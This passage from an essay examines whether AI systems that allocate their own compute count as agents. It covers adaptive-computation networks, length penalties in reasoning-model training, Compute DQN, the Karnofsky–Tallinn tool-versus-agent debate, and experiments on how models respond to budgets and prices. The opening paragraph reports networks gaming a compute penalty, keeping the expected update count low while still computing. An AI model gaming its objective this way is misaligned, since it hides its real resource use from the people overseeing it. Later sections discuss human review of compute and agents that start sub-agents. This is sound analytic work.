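A penalty on compute has to apply to the compute a system actually uses. Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of updates under the halting probabilities instead of the actual number, and the networks learned to avoid the penalty. They put nearly all of the halting probability on the first update, which kept the expected number low, but continued computing and made the later outputs large enough to dominate the average despite their tiny weights.

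*PonderNet* (2021) changed the training method. It runs the network for many updates and averages the prediction errors across the possible stopping points, whereas Graves averaged the outputs. Gwern Branwen's essay counts this kind of adaptive computation among its examples of agent-like choice, but neither network calculates the value of another update. Training sets the balance between error and time, and the halting unit applies it.

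### How reasoning models learn their length

Language models don't need a halting unit, because they can produce a token that ends their reasoning. Developers of reasoning models mostly influence its length through reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token choices in the better attempts more likely. If longer attempts succeed more often on some kind of problem, the model learns to write longer ones for it, even though nobody specified a length.

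A reward for correct answers alone gives the model little reason to be brief on easy problems, where short and long attempts both succeed. So developers may also charge for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens costs 0.01:

| Problem | Attempt | Chance of success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 100% | 0.98 |
| Easy | 10,000 tokens | 100% | 0.90 |
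| Hard | 2,000 tokens | 25% | 0.23 |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens | 75% | 0.65 |

The same reward favors short working on the easy problem and long working on the hard one. If the length penalty were ten times higher, the short attempt at the hard problem would earn 0.05 and the long one −0.25, so the model would learn to be brief on both problems. The developer sets the penalty that determines which lengths training favors, but never chooses the length for a particular question.

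The Kimi K2.5 technical report describes an experiment of this kind by Moonshot. The company had found that a model trained under strict token budgets became concise but later failed to make good use of extra tokens on hard problems. It therefore alternated between two kinds of training. In one, each problem that the model already solved often enough had a token budget based on the length of the model's earlier correct answers. In the other, the model could write up to the full limit. The method shortened the output of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 25–30% on average, with little effect on test scores. These are Moonshot's own results, but they suggest that a good part of the original output did little to improve the answers.

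Some models also adjust the length of their output when a prompt states a price for tokens. But training alone can make length vary between questions. A frozen policy, one that is no longer being trained, will still use more tokens on the kinds of question where doing so earned more reward during training.

A model with access to outside tools must also choose between thinking further and looking something up. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a model should call a tool only when it can't reliably finish the task by reasoning alone. In one simple version of the rule, the model estimates its chance of succeeding without help and keeps reasoning if the estimate is above a threshold. On this view, overthinking means misjudging when to stop reasoning and get help.

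Unlike the value of computation, their rule ignores how much compute is used. A model might be able to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in a thousand tokens, but a calculator would do it with almost no compute. Wang and colleagues reply that a model that delegates such work never gets better at it. That concern is reasonable while a model is still learning, but it is much weaker for a model with a frozen policy, and the operator of such a model would be better off with the calculator.

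### A player that pays for each decision

In most of these systems, the choice of how much to compute is hard to separate from the answer. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made that choice an explicit option in a program that plays Atari games. The baseline was Deep Q-Network (DQN), a well-known design in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible joystick move and the program usually picks the move with the highest estimate. The games run at 60 frames a second and DQN decides every 5 frames, so it makes 12 decisions a second whether or not anything is happening on the screen.

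The modified version, Compute DQN, chooses a move and whether to hold it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. While it holds a move, it does almost no computing. For each new decision, it interprets the screen, chooses a move, stores the experience and learns from it, so the researchers measured compute by the number of decisions. They also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time the program made a decision.

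The program therefore needs no separate system to reason about computing. Suppose it estimates a future reward of 4.10 for moving left for 5 frames and 4.05 for moving left for 40, after subtracting the penalties for computing. Looking again after 5 frames is worth 0.05 more than waiting for 40, so the program chooses 5. This difference is close to Russell and Wefald's value of computation, except that the program has learned its estimates by trial and error.

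The researchers set the penalty per decision separately for each game, dividing the reward that a fully trained DQN collected by the number of decisions it made. If DQN scored 30 points in 1,500 decisions, for example, each decision would subtract 0.02 points. These penalties would cancel out DQN's entire score, so Compute DQN had a strong incentive to play with fewer decisions.

DQN and Compute DQN each trained for 40 million decisions on each of 46 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs with different random seeds. Compute DQN scored higher on 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. It made 3.6 decisions a second on average, compared with DQN's 12.

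It also made those decisions at sensible moments. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once the ball was heading away. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks. The researchers observed these patterns after switching learning off, so a frozen policy could produce them.

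Learning had shaped the policy, though. In training on Breakout, the program halved its decision rate within the first million decisions. It couldn't yet play well enough for frequent decisions to gain more reward than they lost in penalties, so it did best by making fewer. As it played better, the rate rose again.

Compute DQN's scores may have improved partly because it saw more of each game. It made the same number of decisions as DQN but held its moves for longer, so it saw between 262 million and 1,341 million frames per game, against DQN's 200 million. Orenstein and colleagues reply that the games where it saved the most compute weren't generally the ones where its score improved most. They also left out three games that DQN had barely learned to play. Compute DQN did better on two of those and worse on the third, so leaving them out probably didn't inflate its overall improvement.

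A comparison with a slower baseline is more informative. The researchers fixed DQN at 4 decisions a second, close to the rate that Compute DQN had learned, and compared the two on 44 games. Compute DQN did better on 61% of games, down from 75% against the faster baseline. A person could therefore have made most of the saving in compute by setting a lower fixed rate, and would have lost only part of the improvement in scores. The program itself contributed the timing of its decisions and a different rate for each game.

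The experiment can't show that choosing compute turns a tool into an agent, because the baseline was already an agent. DQN chose and carried out moves in pursuit of a score, even though its rate of decisions was fixed. Compute DQN pursued the same score, with an added choice about compute and a penalty for using it.

That extra choice was still a real allocation decision. The program could hold a move for 5 frames or 40, either could be good enough, and it compared their expected results. But the researchers chose the four lengths, the objective and the penalty for each decision. In a further test on three games, they varied the penalty from a tenth of the original to ten times as much, and the program made fewer decisions as the penalty rose. At the highest penalties, it scored lower on Breakout and Asterix as a result, but on Pong it could play almost as well while making decisions at a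 very low rate.

Orenstein and colleagues also describe a case where nobody would need to invent a penalty for computing. A program that keeps a solar panel pointed at the sun runs on some of the panel's electricity, so every computation leaves less to export to the grid. The program could learn for itself how often adjusting the panel is worth the power. Its designer would still have told it to maximize exported power, and a designer who cared more about wear on the motors could give it a different objective, which would change how much it computes.

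## Does a person stand between the answer and the action?

DQN would have been a tool in Karnofsky's sense if the Atari researchers had made it show the move it rated highest on a screen and left the joystick to a human player. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explains why GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute seemed to assume advanced AI would be an agent and neglected a safer alternative.

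He describes the two kinds of system as sets of instructions:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on data set D | The same |
| 2 | Show the user A, its likely effects and the other good options | Carry out A |

His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and then drive the route.

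Karnofsky claims that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate the two steps and attach either version of step 2 to step 1. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top candidates with a score for each. He expects the tool version to be much safer, partly because a person can reject a bad plan, and partly because neither step includes an instruction to maximize anything, so the program has no goal that misleading the user about their choice would serve.

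This test is simple to apply, but a person's absence is little evidence by itself that a system is an agent. The Kubernetes autoscaler starts copies of a program, and a car's stability control adjusts the brakes, without a person approving each action.

### What happens inside step 1

Karnofsky had sketched the calculating step a year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn. The program they discussed predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). It makes no allocation decisions, because the number of possible actions determines how much it computes, just as the length of a list determines how much merge sort computes.

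Few interesting problems are small enough for a program to score every possible plan. If a plan has 10 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10 billion plans, and a program that scores a million per second needs nearly three hours. With 15 steps, it needs about 32 years. A real planner has to skip most plans, so something has to determine which ones it examines and when it stops.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, made a similar point in his reply to Karnofsky, which LessWrong summarizes as a list of ways a tool would be as hard to specify safely as an agent. He observed that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A route planner can use weighted A*, which tries promising routes first and guarantees a route no longer than a set multiple of the best one. A programmer who sets that multiple to 1.2 decides in advance to accept a route of up to 120 kilometres when the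 best is 100, usually in return for much less searching.

A self-allocating system makes that trade while it runs. Under Russell and Wefald's rule, it picks the most valuable computation and performs it. This follows the agent's instructions, with a computation as the action A. So a system can leave its answers for a person to review, as a tool does, and still act on its own processing without review. The program has already used the compute by the time the user sees a route to accept or reject.

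*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software searches well in tool mode. The theory of metareasoning makes Yudkowsky's remark more exact but less alarming. A program needs no goal to choose between computations beyond their value for the answer it is working on.

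In 2011, Tallinn worried that a question-answering system might turn the whole planet into "computronium", an imaginary material that does nothing but compute, in order to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky replied that his program would have no authority to obtain hardware, and would run data through the hardware it already had and report the result. Tallinn later proposed testing designers of such systems by asking what their system would do with a hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what guarantees that working on it has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky accepted this as a reasonable test for designers who worry that their system is unsafe, but he didn't think his was unsafe.

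Karnofsky's answer works well for a program on fixed hardware with a time limit, which at worst uses up its allowance on a hopeless question and fails. His answer doesn't cover systems with delegated authority, where working out the answer includes starting more model instances or renting machines. When a user asks Kimi's orchestrator for a web page, starting sub-agents is part of step 1, and Karnofsky's criterion requires a person only after that step.

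### Asking before computing

Karnofsky's treatment of data suggests a fix. Some critics had told him that a tool would need to gather information, and that doing so is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool uses the data it is given, except perhaps for a few simple, safe ways of fetching more that its designers approved beforehand. If other data would improve its results, it can explain which data would help and why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once the system had proved to handle them well.

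The same arrangement would work for compute. After ten minutes, a planner could show its best route and estimate that another hour has a 30% chance of shortening it by at least five kilometres. The user would decide whether to run the planner for that hour. This would move the allocation decision from step 1 to step 2, so the system would be a tool with respect to both its compute and its answer.

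The drawback of requiring a person's approval is that the system has to wait for it. If a model computes for one minute and then waits ten minutes for approval, any processors reserved for it are idle for 91% of the time. Tallinn expected competition to push developers to cut the time a system spends waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't think it mattered much to their dispute.

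Programmers long ago stopped making software ask users about small allocations. Karnofsky had said that nearly all software makes suggestions to people, and Yudkowsky's first counterexample was a computer reassigning its own memory, which it does without asking for approval. Asking would take more of the user's time than the memory is worth. The sensible arrangement is therefore to allow small commitments automatically and require approval for large ones. A person who sets such a threshold has reviewed the range of allocations it permits, but not the individual allocations within that range.

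### Does computing count as acting?

Running a calculation has effects of its own, even when the plan it evaluates is harmless. Someone defending the simple criterion could reply that computation inside a machine isn't an action, because it changes nothing outside. Karnofsky says something similar about prediction, that a program must be able to estimate what an action would do without performing it, as people can. This is true of the action being considered, since a program that considers deleting a file hasn't deleted it, but it doesn't show that the calculation itself has no effects.

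The costs can be large. Mo Putera quotes an account of a team of AI agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 5,000 a second. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 167 years to read it all. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $60,000, whether or not anybody accepted the proof.

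No later decision about an answer can recover the energy used to compute it, either. Keeping fifty processors busy for an extra day, at a kilowatt each, uses another 1,200 kilowatt-hours. The solar-panel controller is the clearest example because its computing uses power it would otherwise export.

On shared machines, a job that takes more processors may also delay other people's work. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and one job expands from 20 of them to 90. A colleague's job that needs 40 could have started immediately but now has to wait. This delay happens even if the first job never displays an answer, and a person who does read an answer from it may not know that the colleague exists.

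Merge sort also uses electricity and occupies a processor. If that made a computation an action, every running program would be acting, and the criterion would not separate agents from tools. This is a fair objection to calling a system an agent because its computing uses resources. Computing still has outside effects, though, and merge sort and a self-allocating system differ importantly in who accepts them. Whoever submits a list to merge sort accepts an amount of resource use that the list determines, whereas a self-allocating system chooses the amount from a range, and other people bear the effects.

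How much a person has approved then depends on the width of that range. If the cap is $5, the user has accepted any bill up to $5 and has little reason to object when the system spends $4.80. If requests normally cost $5 and the cap is $100,000, the user has in practice approved nothing about the amount. Both systems could display their answers on the same screen, so anyone assessing them would learn more from the cap than from the screen.

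### What the person gets to see

A person's review is also only as good as the information in step 2. Armstrong (2012) pointed out in the LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* that a very capable system's best plan will read more like a list of programs to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send than like "cure all diseases". The user has to rely on the system's summary of where the plan leads, and Armstrong thinks writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

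If the designers specify what a good summary must cover but forget to include people's freedom to run their own lives, a plan that removes that freedom could look excellent, and the user might well approve it. The designers couldn't fix this simply by asking people to pick the better of two summaries, because those people wouldn't know what plan each one was summarizing. In a smaller example from Yudkowsky, a chess computer's full explanation for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of move sequences.

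Commenters on the post thought that Armstrong had attacked something Karnofsky never proposed. One suspected that Karnofsky meant systems that were both more transparent and less powerful. Another gave the example of a spam filter, whose designers understand how it works and what to adjust even though they can't interpret every number in it. A third pointed out that a tool only reports which plans score highest and doesn't have to choose its words for their effect on the reader, as it would have to in Armstrong's most sinister cases.

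These replies work well for Google Maps but rather badly for language models, because few people can inspect how a model arrived at a plan, even when they can read its written reasoning. The third commenter's distinction still matters, though, because a summary can leave out something important without any attempt to manipulate the reader.

Programs routinely omit how much compute they used. A delivery planner that stopped after a second and one that searched for an hour may both display "209 kilometres". The reader can't tell whether the program stopped because it had nothing useful left to try or because it estimated that further searching wasn't worth the compute. An easy remedy is to show the amount of compute used, the cap and the reason for stopping. A model may give the wrong reason, but the operator can get the amount from billing records or logs, which don't depend on what the model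 reports.

Armstrong also noticed that many plans would go better with the AI's continued help, so a tool would tend to recommend plans that bring people back to it. A tool asked to organize a research project might propose doing thousands of hours of further computing itself, and that may be excellent advice. The user sees this request before anyone grants it, but saw no such request for the compute the tool used to write the plan.

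A commenter on *Objection 2* mocked the safeguard by describing a program that finds the best action for "peace on earth" and tells the user to press Enter to achieve it. The user stands between the answer and the action but has no grounds for refusing. Asking a person to approve "additional compute" without giving an amount or a reason would be about as ineffective.

### Whose goals are they?

One LessWrong commenter asked what would be left of the distinction if nobody could use the words "tool" and "agent", and suggested that an agent has its own goals while a tool has someone else's. This makes some sense for people, who can work for themselves or for an employer. But the commenter saw a difficulty with machines, and asked what separates a tool ordered to reach a goal from an agent programmed with the same goal. Another reader answered that the agent carries out its plan and the tool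 reports it, which is Karnofsky's criterion. A third objected that reporting is also an action, since what a system tells people affects what they do.

Compute DQN shows that a system's "own" goal can mean two things. The researchers gave it the goal of economizing on compute, and it kept economizing after they stopped training it. If a goal belongs to whoever put it there, every trained system is a tool, including one that moves money between bank accounts by itself. But if it belongs to the system now pursuing it, even a chess engine has its own goals, so neither reading distinguishes self-allocating systems from others.

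Looking for a conflict between goals is more useful. Suppose a developer has trained a model to persist with hard problems, but an operator wants quick, cheap answers. The operator can ask for brevity and measure the tokens. If the model still writes 30,000 tokens when 3,000 would be enough, it isn't serving the operator's goal, and it hardly matters to the operator whether persistence is the model's goal or its developer's.

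In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI is always a tool. She is responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that current machines can do none of this. In her view, people supply the purposes, and they should keep control of the technology and be accountable for it.

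A system that allocates its own compute, checking its progress and stopping when further work looks pointless, regulates itself in some sense, but Margaryan could reply that this doesn't make it an agent. She criticizes writers who equate "algorithmic functionality with agency", and a stopping rule is algorithmic functionality. If agency requires intention in her full human sense, no pattern of token use will establish it.

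Her division between human purposes and technical means is harder to maintain. For a single task, how long to compute is usually a question of means. But if two teams share ten million tokens a day and the system spends nine million on the first team's question, it has in effect ranked that team's purpose above the other's, which is a decision the person in charge would expect to make. The system needs no new goal to do this, because it only has to divide a limited supply among the goals it was given.

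Margaryan's view is strongest on responsibility. The person who set the ten-million limit and let the system divide it should answer for the result, and "the model chose" is no excuse. But that person can be responsible for an allocation without having made it or even known about it. Under Margaryan's definition, merge sort and the system with the shared budget are both tools, yet only the system needs a separate limit for each team.

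### How the forecast has fared

Karnofsky also believed that general AI could be built as a tool, and that this should be "our default picture" of how it would work, because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. In the 2011 exchange he added that he expected restraint, because people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. Tallinn considered a scenario in which the first general AI would be a planner that only reports, with no side effects such as "tapping into additional resources", and nobody would use it to build another kind of AI. He gave this scenario a probability below 10%, and probably below 1%.

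Readers of *Objection 2* disagreed with Karnofsky about incentives. One listed self-driving cars, trading algorithms and autopilots as machines that people already let act because of their speed and ability, and expected tools not to remain "mere tools for long". In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) later recounted that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unworried about the risks. After getting to know the field better, he no longer assumed that they had such a strong reason for being unworried.

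In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum responded to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One thought Karnofsky had more or less foreseen systems that generate text on request, but that Gwern's opposing prediction was proving more accurate because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new models were far more general than the tool camp had expected and had become that general with surprisingly little agency.

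The second reader's verdict has held up less well. The restraint Karnofsky expected didn't hold companies back for long. By October 2026, they were selling coding agents that run commands on a customer's computer and swarms that start their own sub-agents, although researchers were still arguing in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

He was closer to the truth about whether the two steps can be separated. Moonshot's app let the user choose between a mode that answers and a mode that acts, so a developer can attach the second step or leave it off. Many people still use AI mainly to get answers. If "default" means what a system does when nobody has asked for more, his claim that tools would be the default has held up reasonably well. It looks wrong as a forecast of where developers would take the most capable systems, although people who don't think general AI exists yet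 could say that the forecast hasn't yet been tested.

Nobody in 2012 seems to have predicted how the tool and agent designs would combine. Karnofsky's tool ran a calculation on fixed hardware and reported the result. The agents that wrote the Fermat proof also produced something people could inspect, and Lean could check it line by line. That project resembles Google Maps in step 2, reporting the result, but step 1, the calculation, was done by a team of agents working for nearly two weeks.

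## Does the allocation respond to its consequences?

Karnofsky's criterion depends on who acts on an answer. Other writers define an agent as a system that behaves as it does because of the results of its behavior. This definition could separate a system that uses compute for what it achieves from one that only uses a lot of it. Several of these writers start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can explain the same object in more than one way, and that some objects are easier to predict in one way than another.

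Someone who takes the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from the laws of physics and what the object is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the object will do what its makers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent with beliefs and desires would do in the object's place. To predict how long a chess program will search, an engineer could read its clock rule, while a spectator could assume that it "wants" to think hard about difficult positions, and both predictions might be right to within a second.

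### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. To describe a system as a device, an observer states directly which output follows from each input. To describe it as an agent, the observer names a function that the system optimizes and derives the outputs from that. The observer then works out how probable the system's actual behavior is under each kind of description, averaging over many possible devices and many possible goals. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

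P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) ÷ [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

Suppose a customer has a log of ten allocations by a scheduler, a program that hands out processor time. The customer's best list of the scheduler's habits ("image jobs get about an hour") gives each logged amount a probability of 0.5. Assuming instead that the scheduler balances speed against cost gives each amount a probability of 0.8. That assumption makes the whole log about 110 times as probable as the list does, so the customer should be 99% confident that the scheduler is an agent.

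The engineer who wrote the scheduler knows its rule and can predict every amount with certainty. For the engineer, the log has a probability of 1 if the scheduler is a device and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, if it is an agent. The same formula gives a 90% probability that the scheduler is a device. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective and expect it to vary with the observer's background knowledge.

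They tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of fixed reactions. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better fit:

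| Behavior | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |
| Changes balloon partway, if the observer allows for changes of goal | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
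| The same path, if the observer assumes a single goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the gap of about 6.9 means that the path is roughly 940 times as probable under the agent description. The last two rows are for the same path, and the verdict depends on whether the observer included agents that change their minds.

A thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple, so neither description has much advantage. An autoscaler is also close to borderline, because its formula is hardly longer than the description "keep load near 60%".

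A frozen language model could fall clearly on the agent side. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which picks strong moves in the board game Go by a fixed calculation, even without any search. Describing that calculation takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts the moves quite well. If a language model's token counts similarly track how useful the tokens are, "it uses tokens where they help" may be the best available description of its allocations.

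### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method. When a system has very few possible behaviors, such as a single choice between two options, any description of its behavior is already short, so naming a goal can't shorten it. The method also considers only what the system actually does, and a system can be optimal for a goal by accident, as a rock is for stopping water when it is the right size to block a pipe.

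The complaint about short descriptions applies to a router that chooses once between a fast mode and a thinking mode, though a log of a thousand such choices would give an observer plenty to compress. The rock is a slightly unfair example, since "it stays where it is" is a good device description. But a compute setting can be ideal by accident. A fixed setting of 8,000 tokens per question might be ideal for one customer's workload, and an observer couldn't tell from that customer's log whether anything had aimed for the ideal amount.

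Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

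0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse aims left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start aiming left. It should also aim left if q keeps its original value but the ice gets slippery enough to lower p to 0.25. It would then usually slip the opposite way and end up on the right, where the cheese usually is.

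The mouse has to know about the change. If someone secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse will still go right, which shows only that it didn't know the cheese had moved. It could learn about a lasting change over repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account when settling on its policy from changes made afterwards, which it has no chance to adapt to.

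They also check why the mouse responds. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the position of the cheese. If its choices still followed the cheese, the cheese would be influencing them in some way unrelated to the mouse getting it.

### The same test for compute

An evaluator can turn this into a procedure:

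1. Record how much compute the system commits to each of a set of tasks.
2. Change what extra compute achieves or costs, by enough that a different amount would be best.
3. Make the change known, by letting the system measure the results, stating the change in its prompt, or training it again.
4. Run similar tasks and see whether the amounts move in the direction that serves the objective.
5. As a check, remove the effect of compute on the outcome and see whether the response disappears.

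Step 5 checks whether the model has merely learned to be brief whenever a prompt mentions money. The evaluator could tell the model that the job costs a flat $500 however many tokens it uses. If the model shortens its work as much as it does under a high price per token, it is reacting to the mention of a price rather than to what its tokens cost.

Suppose the autoscaler has 4 copies of a website at 90% load and a target of 60%, but all copies keep retrying a jammed database, so each one runs at 90% however many there are. The formula gives 6 copies, then 9, then 14, then 21, and so on up to the engineer's maximum. The autoscaler keeps receiving new load figures, which are evidence that the extra copies are useless, but it fails the test because its rule never compares the load before and after an increase.

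An engineer could add a rule that makes the autoscaler stop after two increases that achieve nothing, and it would then respond properly to the jammed database. It is harder to say whether the autoscaler would have adapted its policy or only followed a slightly longer one. The same difficulty arises with language models.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. By their definition, the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the larger system of the thermostat and the process that created it would have adapted, and that system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this insight important because simple agents get much of their direction towards a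 goal from whatever created them.

If designers are included, almost any artefact passes the test. Merge sort and its programmer together adapt well to changed circumstances, but the programmer does most of the adapting. Training is a more interesting case because it can adapt a policy without anybody noticing that the old one has stopped working. If a developer raises the penalty for length far enough and trains the model again, the model will learn to write shorter attempts even at hard problems, much as Orenstein and colleagues' Atari player learned to make fewer decisions under higher penalties.

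Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. If the price of compute rises tenfold after training ends, the frozen policy on its own keeps using the same amounts.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,319 school mathematics problems under different caps on the length of its answers. The prompts stayed the same, so the model was not told about the caps. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it solved 93% of the problems. With a cap of 256, the software cut off 59% of its answers, and it solved only 52%. In a separate run with its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256, the software cut off every response. The model spent all 256 tokens on reasoning before it could give an answer, and scored 8.4%.

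The model was not told that it had only 256 words left, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it can adapt. A person who knew about the limit would have skipped to the answer. Testing whether the model would do the same requires telling it the limit.

### Telling a model the price

The verdict on frozen policies may not apply to language models, because their prompts can describe a change in circumstances. The weights stay fixed, but the output can depend on a sentence such as "each search now costs $100". Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, count this as a kind of adaptation. Their definition of agency, based on that of Kenton and colleagues, requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They hold that a thermostat does not adapt, but that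 a language model shows "contextual" adaptation, which means it adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters.

The easiest test is whether a model keeps to a token budget in its prompt. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model asked to use 50 tokens used 86, still several times fewer than without the request. Current small models are not much more exact. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to use 256 tokens on school mathematics problems, it used 433 on average over five runs. When he asked for 1,024, it used 735, so a budget four times as large produced 1.7 times as many tokens, with almost no change in accuracy.

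The model responded in the right direction, but a budget of this kind is an instruction about how much compute to use, so a model that obeys it hasn't worked anything out from the consequences. A price is a better test because the model has to infer the amount.

Raising the allowance alone is an even weaker test of whether the allocation responds to its consequences. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether the developer allowed 1,000 or 20,000. An ideal allocator would also have ignored the extra allowance, because it changed neither the price of a token nor what further reasoning could achieve. In one configuration, accuracy was 96.1% with an allowance of either 1,000 or 5,000 tokens.

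The most thorough experiment with prices concerns web searches, which compete with a model's own reasoning for the same money. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, things and other subjects taken from real chat logs. For each one, a model could answer from memory or search first. The researchers first compared what the models chose, with no price attached, with the best choices in hindsight:

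| Model | Searches chosen | Searches in the best policy | Score if it never searches | Score with its own choices | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 57% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

No real system could reach the last column, because that policy depends on knowing in advance how each search will turn out. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as that policy but gained nothing from searching, so it must have searched for many of the wrong subjects. Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither allocated searches question by question.

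Wu and colleagues then gave the models a budget of $10,000 for the whole set and varied the price of a search from nothing to $10,000. At $25 the budget covers 400 searches, at $100 it covers 100, and at the top price it covers one. Each prompt gave the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also gave the number of searches the model could still afford, while in the other the model had to calculate this itself. As the price rises, a model that responds to consequences should search less and save its searches for the subjects where they help most.

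The models responded poorly to the price of searching, in ways that were uneven and sometimes counterproductive. They often overspent when the prompt included the budget, and lost track of it when they had to calculate. Most gained slightly more from searching when the prompt didn't include any information about cost.

This is fairly strong evidence that a stated price doesn't reliably produce sensible allocation, but it isn't evidence that models can't allocate sensibly. The money was imaginary, the price applied to searches rather than the models' own tokens, and the researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens. Six of the seven models were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may well do better.

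Wu and colleagues also found that the models' internal states contained better information than the models used. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed help with a question. With searches limited to 40% of the subjects, one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.74 when it made its own choices and 0.78 when the classifier ranked the subjects. With searches limited to 20%, however, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better on its own than with the classifier.

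Developers can also train models to follow budgets. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into a model's reasoning to control its length, and trains the model with a reward that accounts for length. On competition mathematics, two small models came closer to their budgets than models trained by other methods, and accuracy rose by 4.9% on average. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to predict its own token budget from a question's difficulty and then keep to it. The resulting policies are still frozen, but they cover a range of budgets.

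In other systems, people write the adaptation into the prompt. *JET* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about large collections of code, reproduces one such prompt. After every tool call, the software shows the model how many calls remain. With 30–70% left, the prompt instructs the model to make two or three precise searches. With less than 10% left, the model may make one lightweight search or view one file, and only if that is essential. A model that uses fewer calls as its budget runs down may only be following these instructions. To find out, an evaluator would have to delete them and leave only the count.

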